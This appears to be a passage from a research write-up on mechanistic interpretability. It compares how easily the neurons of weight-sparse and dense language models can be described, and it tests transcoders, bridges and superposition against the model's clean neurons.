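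The researchers tested 100 random neurons from this model and from several dense models. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from its strongest examples, then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples would activate it. Ten of the 20 did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
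| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model's neurons were more selective, but it needed eight times as many of them to reach the same loss as a dense model. Within the sparse models, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 raised the loss about as much as a 2.3-fold reduction in width.

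The wide dense model's score is harder to explain by a shortage of neurons alone. The model had 8,192 neurons, eight times as many as the 1,024-neuron model, and only simple stories to learn from, but its neurons were barely easier to describe. Perhaps even 8,192 neurons were too few for all the useful features, or perhaps training mixes features whenever nothing discourages it, as in the small network that Adler and colleagues examined. An even wider dense model could help distinguish these explanations.

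The first-layer neurons in a random sample responded to "good" and "great", to "who" and "whom", and to planning verbs such as "discuss" and "brainstorm". In the third layer, one neuron responded to the lesson a character learns at the end of a story. A neuron in the fourth layer responded to the punctuation just before the story reveals something surprising. This progression from words to story elements is only rough, since a neuron in the last layer responded to loud noises.

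Korznikov and colleagues also published weaker examples, which address the main problem with the SoLU ratings. At about a tenth of its maximum, the "good" neuron still fired on "great", as well as on "fun" and "Sure". The weak examples for the surprising-revelations neuron were less consistent and included "that", "it" and "in". The first-layer neuron fired on only 0.12% of tokens, but it was not as narrow as a detector for one word.

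### Using clean neurons to test other methods

Because this model's real units are known, researchers can use them to check the methods they apply to ordinary models. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder on the third MLP layer, with as many features as the layer had neurons and the same limit of eight active at once. They compared each neuron with its closest feature. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the output weights and 0.56 for the input weights. A sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's output did worse, averaging 0.47 for the output weights.

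Transcoders find few "neuron features" in the early layers of Gemma and other models, but this is weak evidence that those layers have few clean neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski counted a match only if both similarities exceeded 0.6 or 0.7, and many of the real units in the sparse model would fail that test.

### Do ordinary models contain the same features?

Selective neurons in a constrained model show that a network can model language using such features, but an ordinary model may not use the same ones, because the constraint could have created them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found small circuits using ordinary neurons, so finding such circuits doesn't require a constraint.

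Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges to translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. So the dense model carries this information in a form that the bridge can alter. But training had forced the two models to correspond, and the change was to the residual stream just before the last attention layer. The experiment doesn't show which neurons in the dense model, early or late, compute the type of quote.

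Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, turning clean neurons into mixed ones. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse model's third layer, which has 8,192. For each original neuron, they measured the average activity of the new neurons when it fired. About 20 new neurons accounted for 80% of that activity, and about 150 original neurons accounted for 80% of each new neuron's activity. One new neuron combined responses to "own", "they", "together" and "upon".

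This is the kind of code that superposition predicts, though the figure of 20 may be too high. Eight original neurons are active on a typical token, so when one fires, the measurement also picks up the new neurons that represent the other seven. The same problem affects the finding that features which often occur together tend to share new neurons. The measurement would make them appear to share neurons even if they didn't, and in toy models such features tend to avoid sharing.

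The experiment shows that a compressed layer can have mixed neurons, but it doesn't show that compression caused the mixing. To show that, the team would also need to train a dense layer with all 8,192 neurons to imitate the original. If that layer's neurons were not mixed, a shortage of neurons would be the likely cause of the mixing in the smaller layer. However, the low score of the wide dense model suggests that the full-size layer's neurons might well be mixed too.
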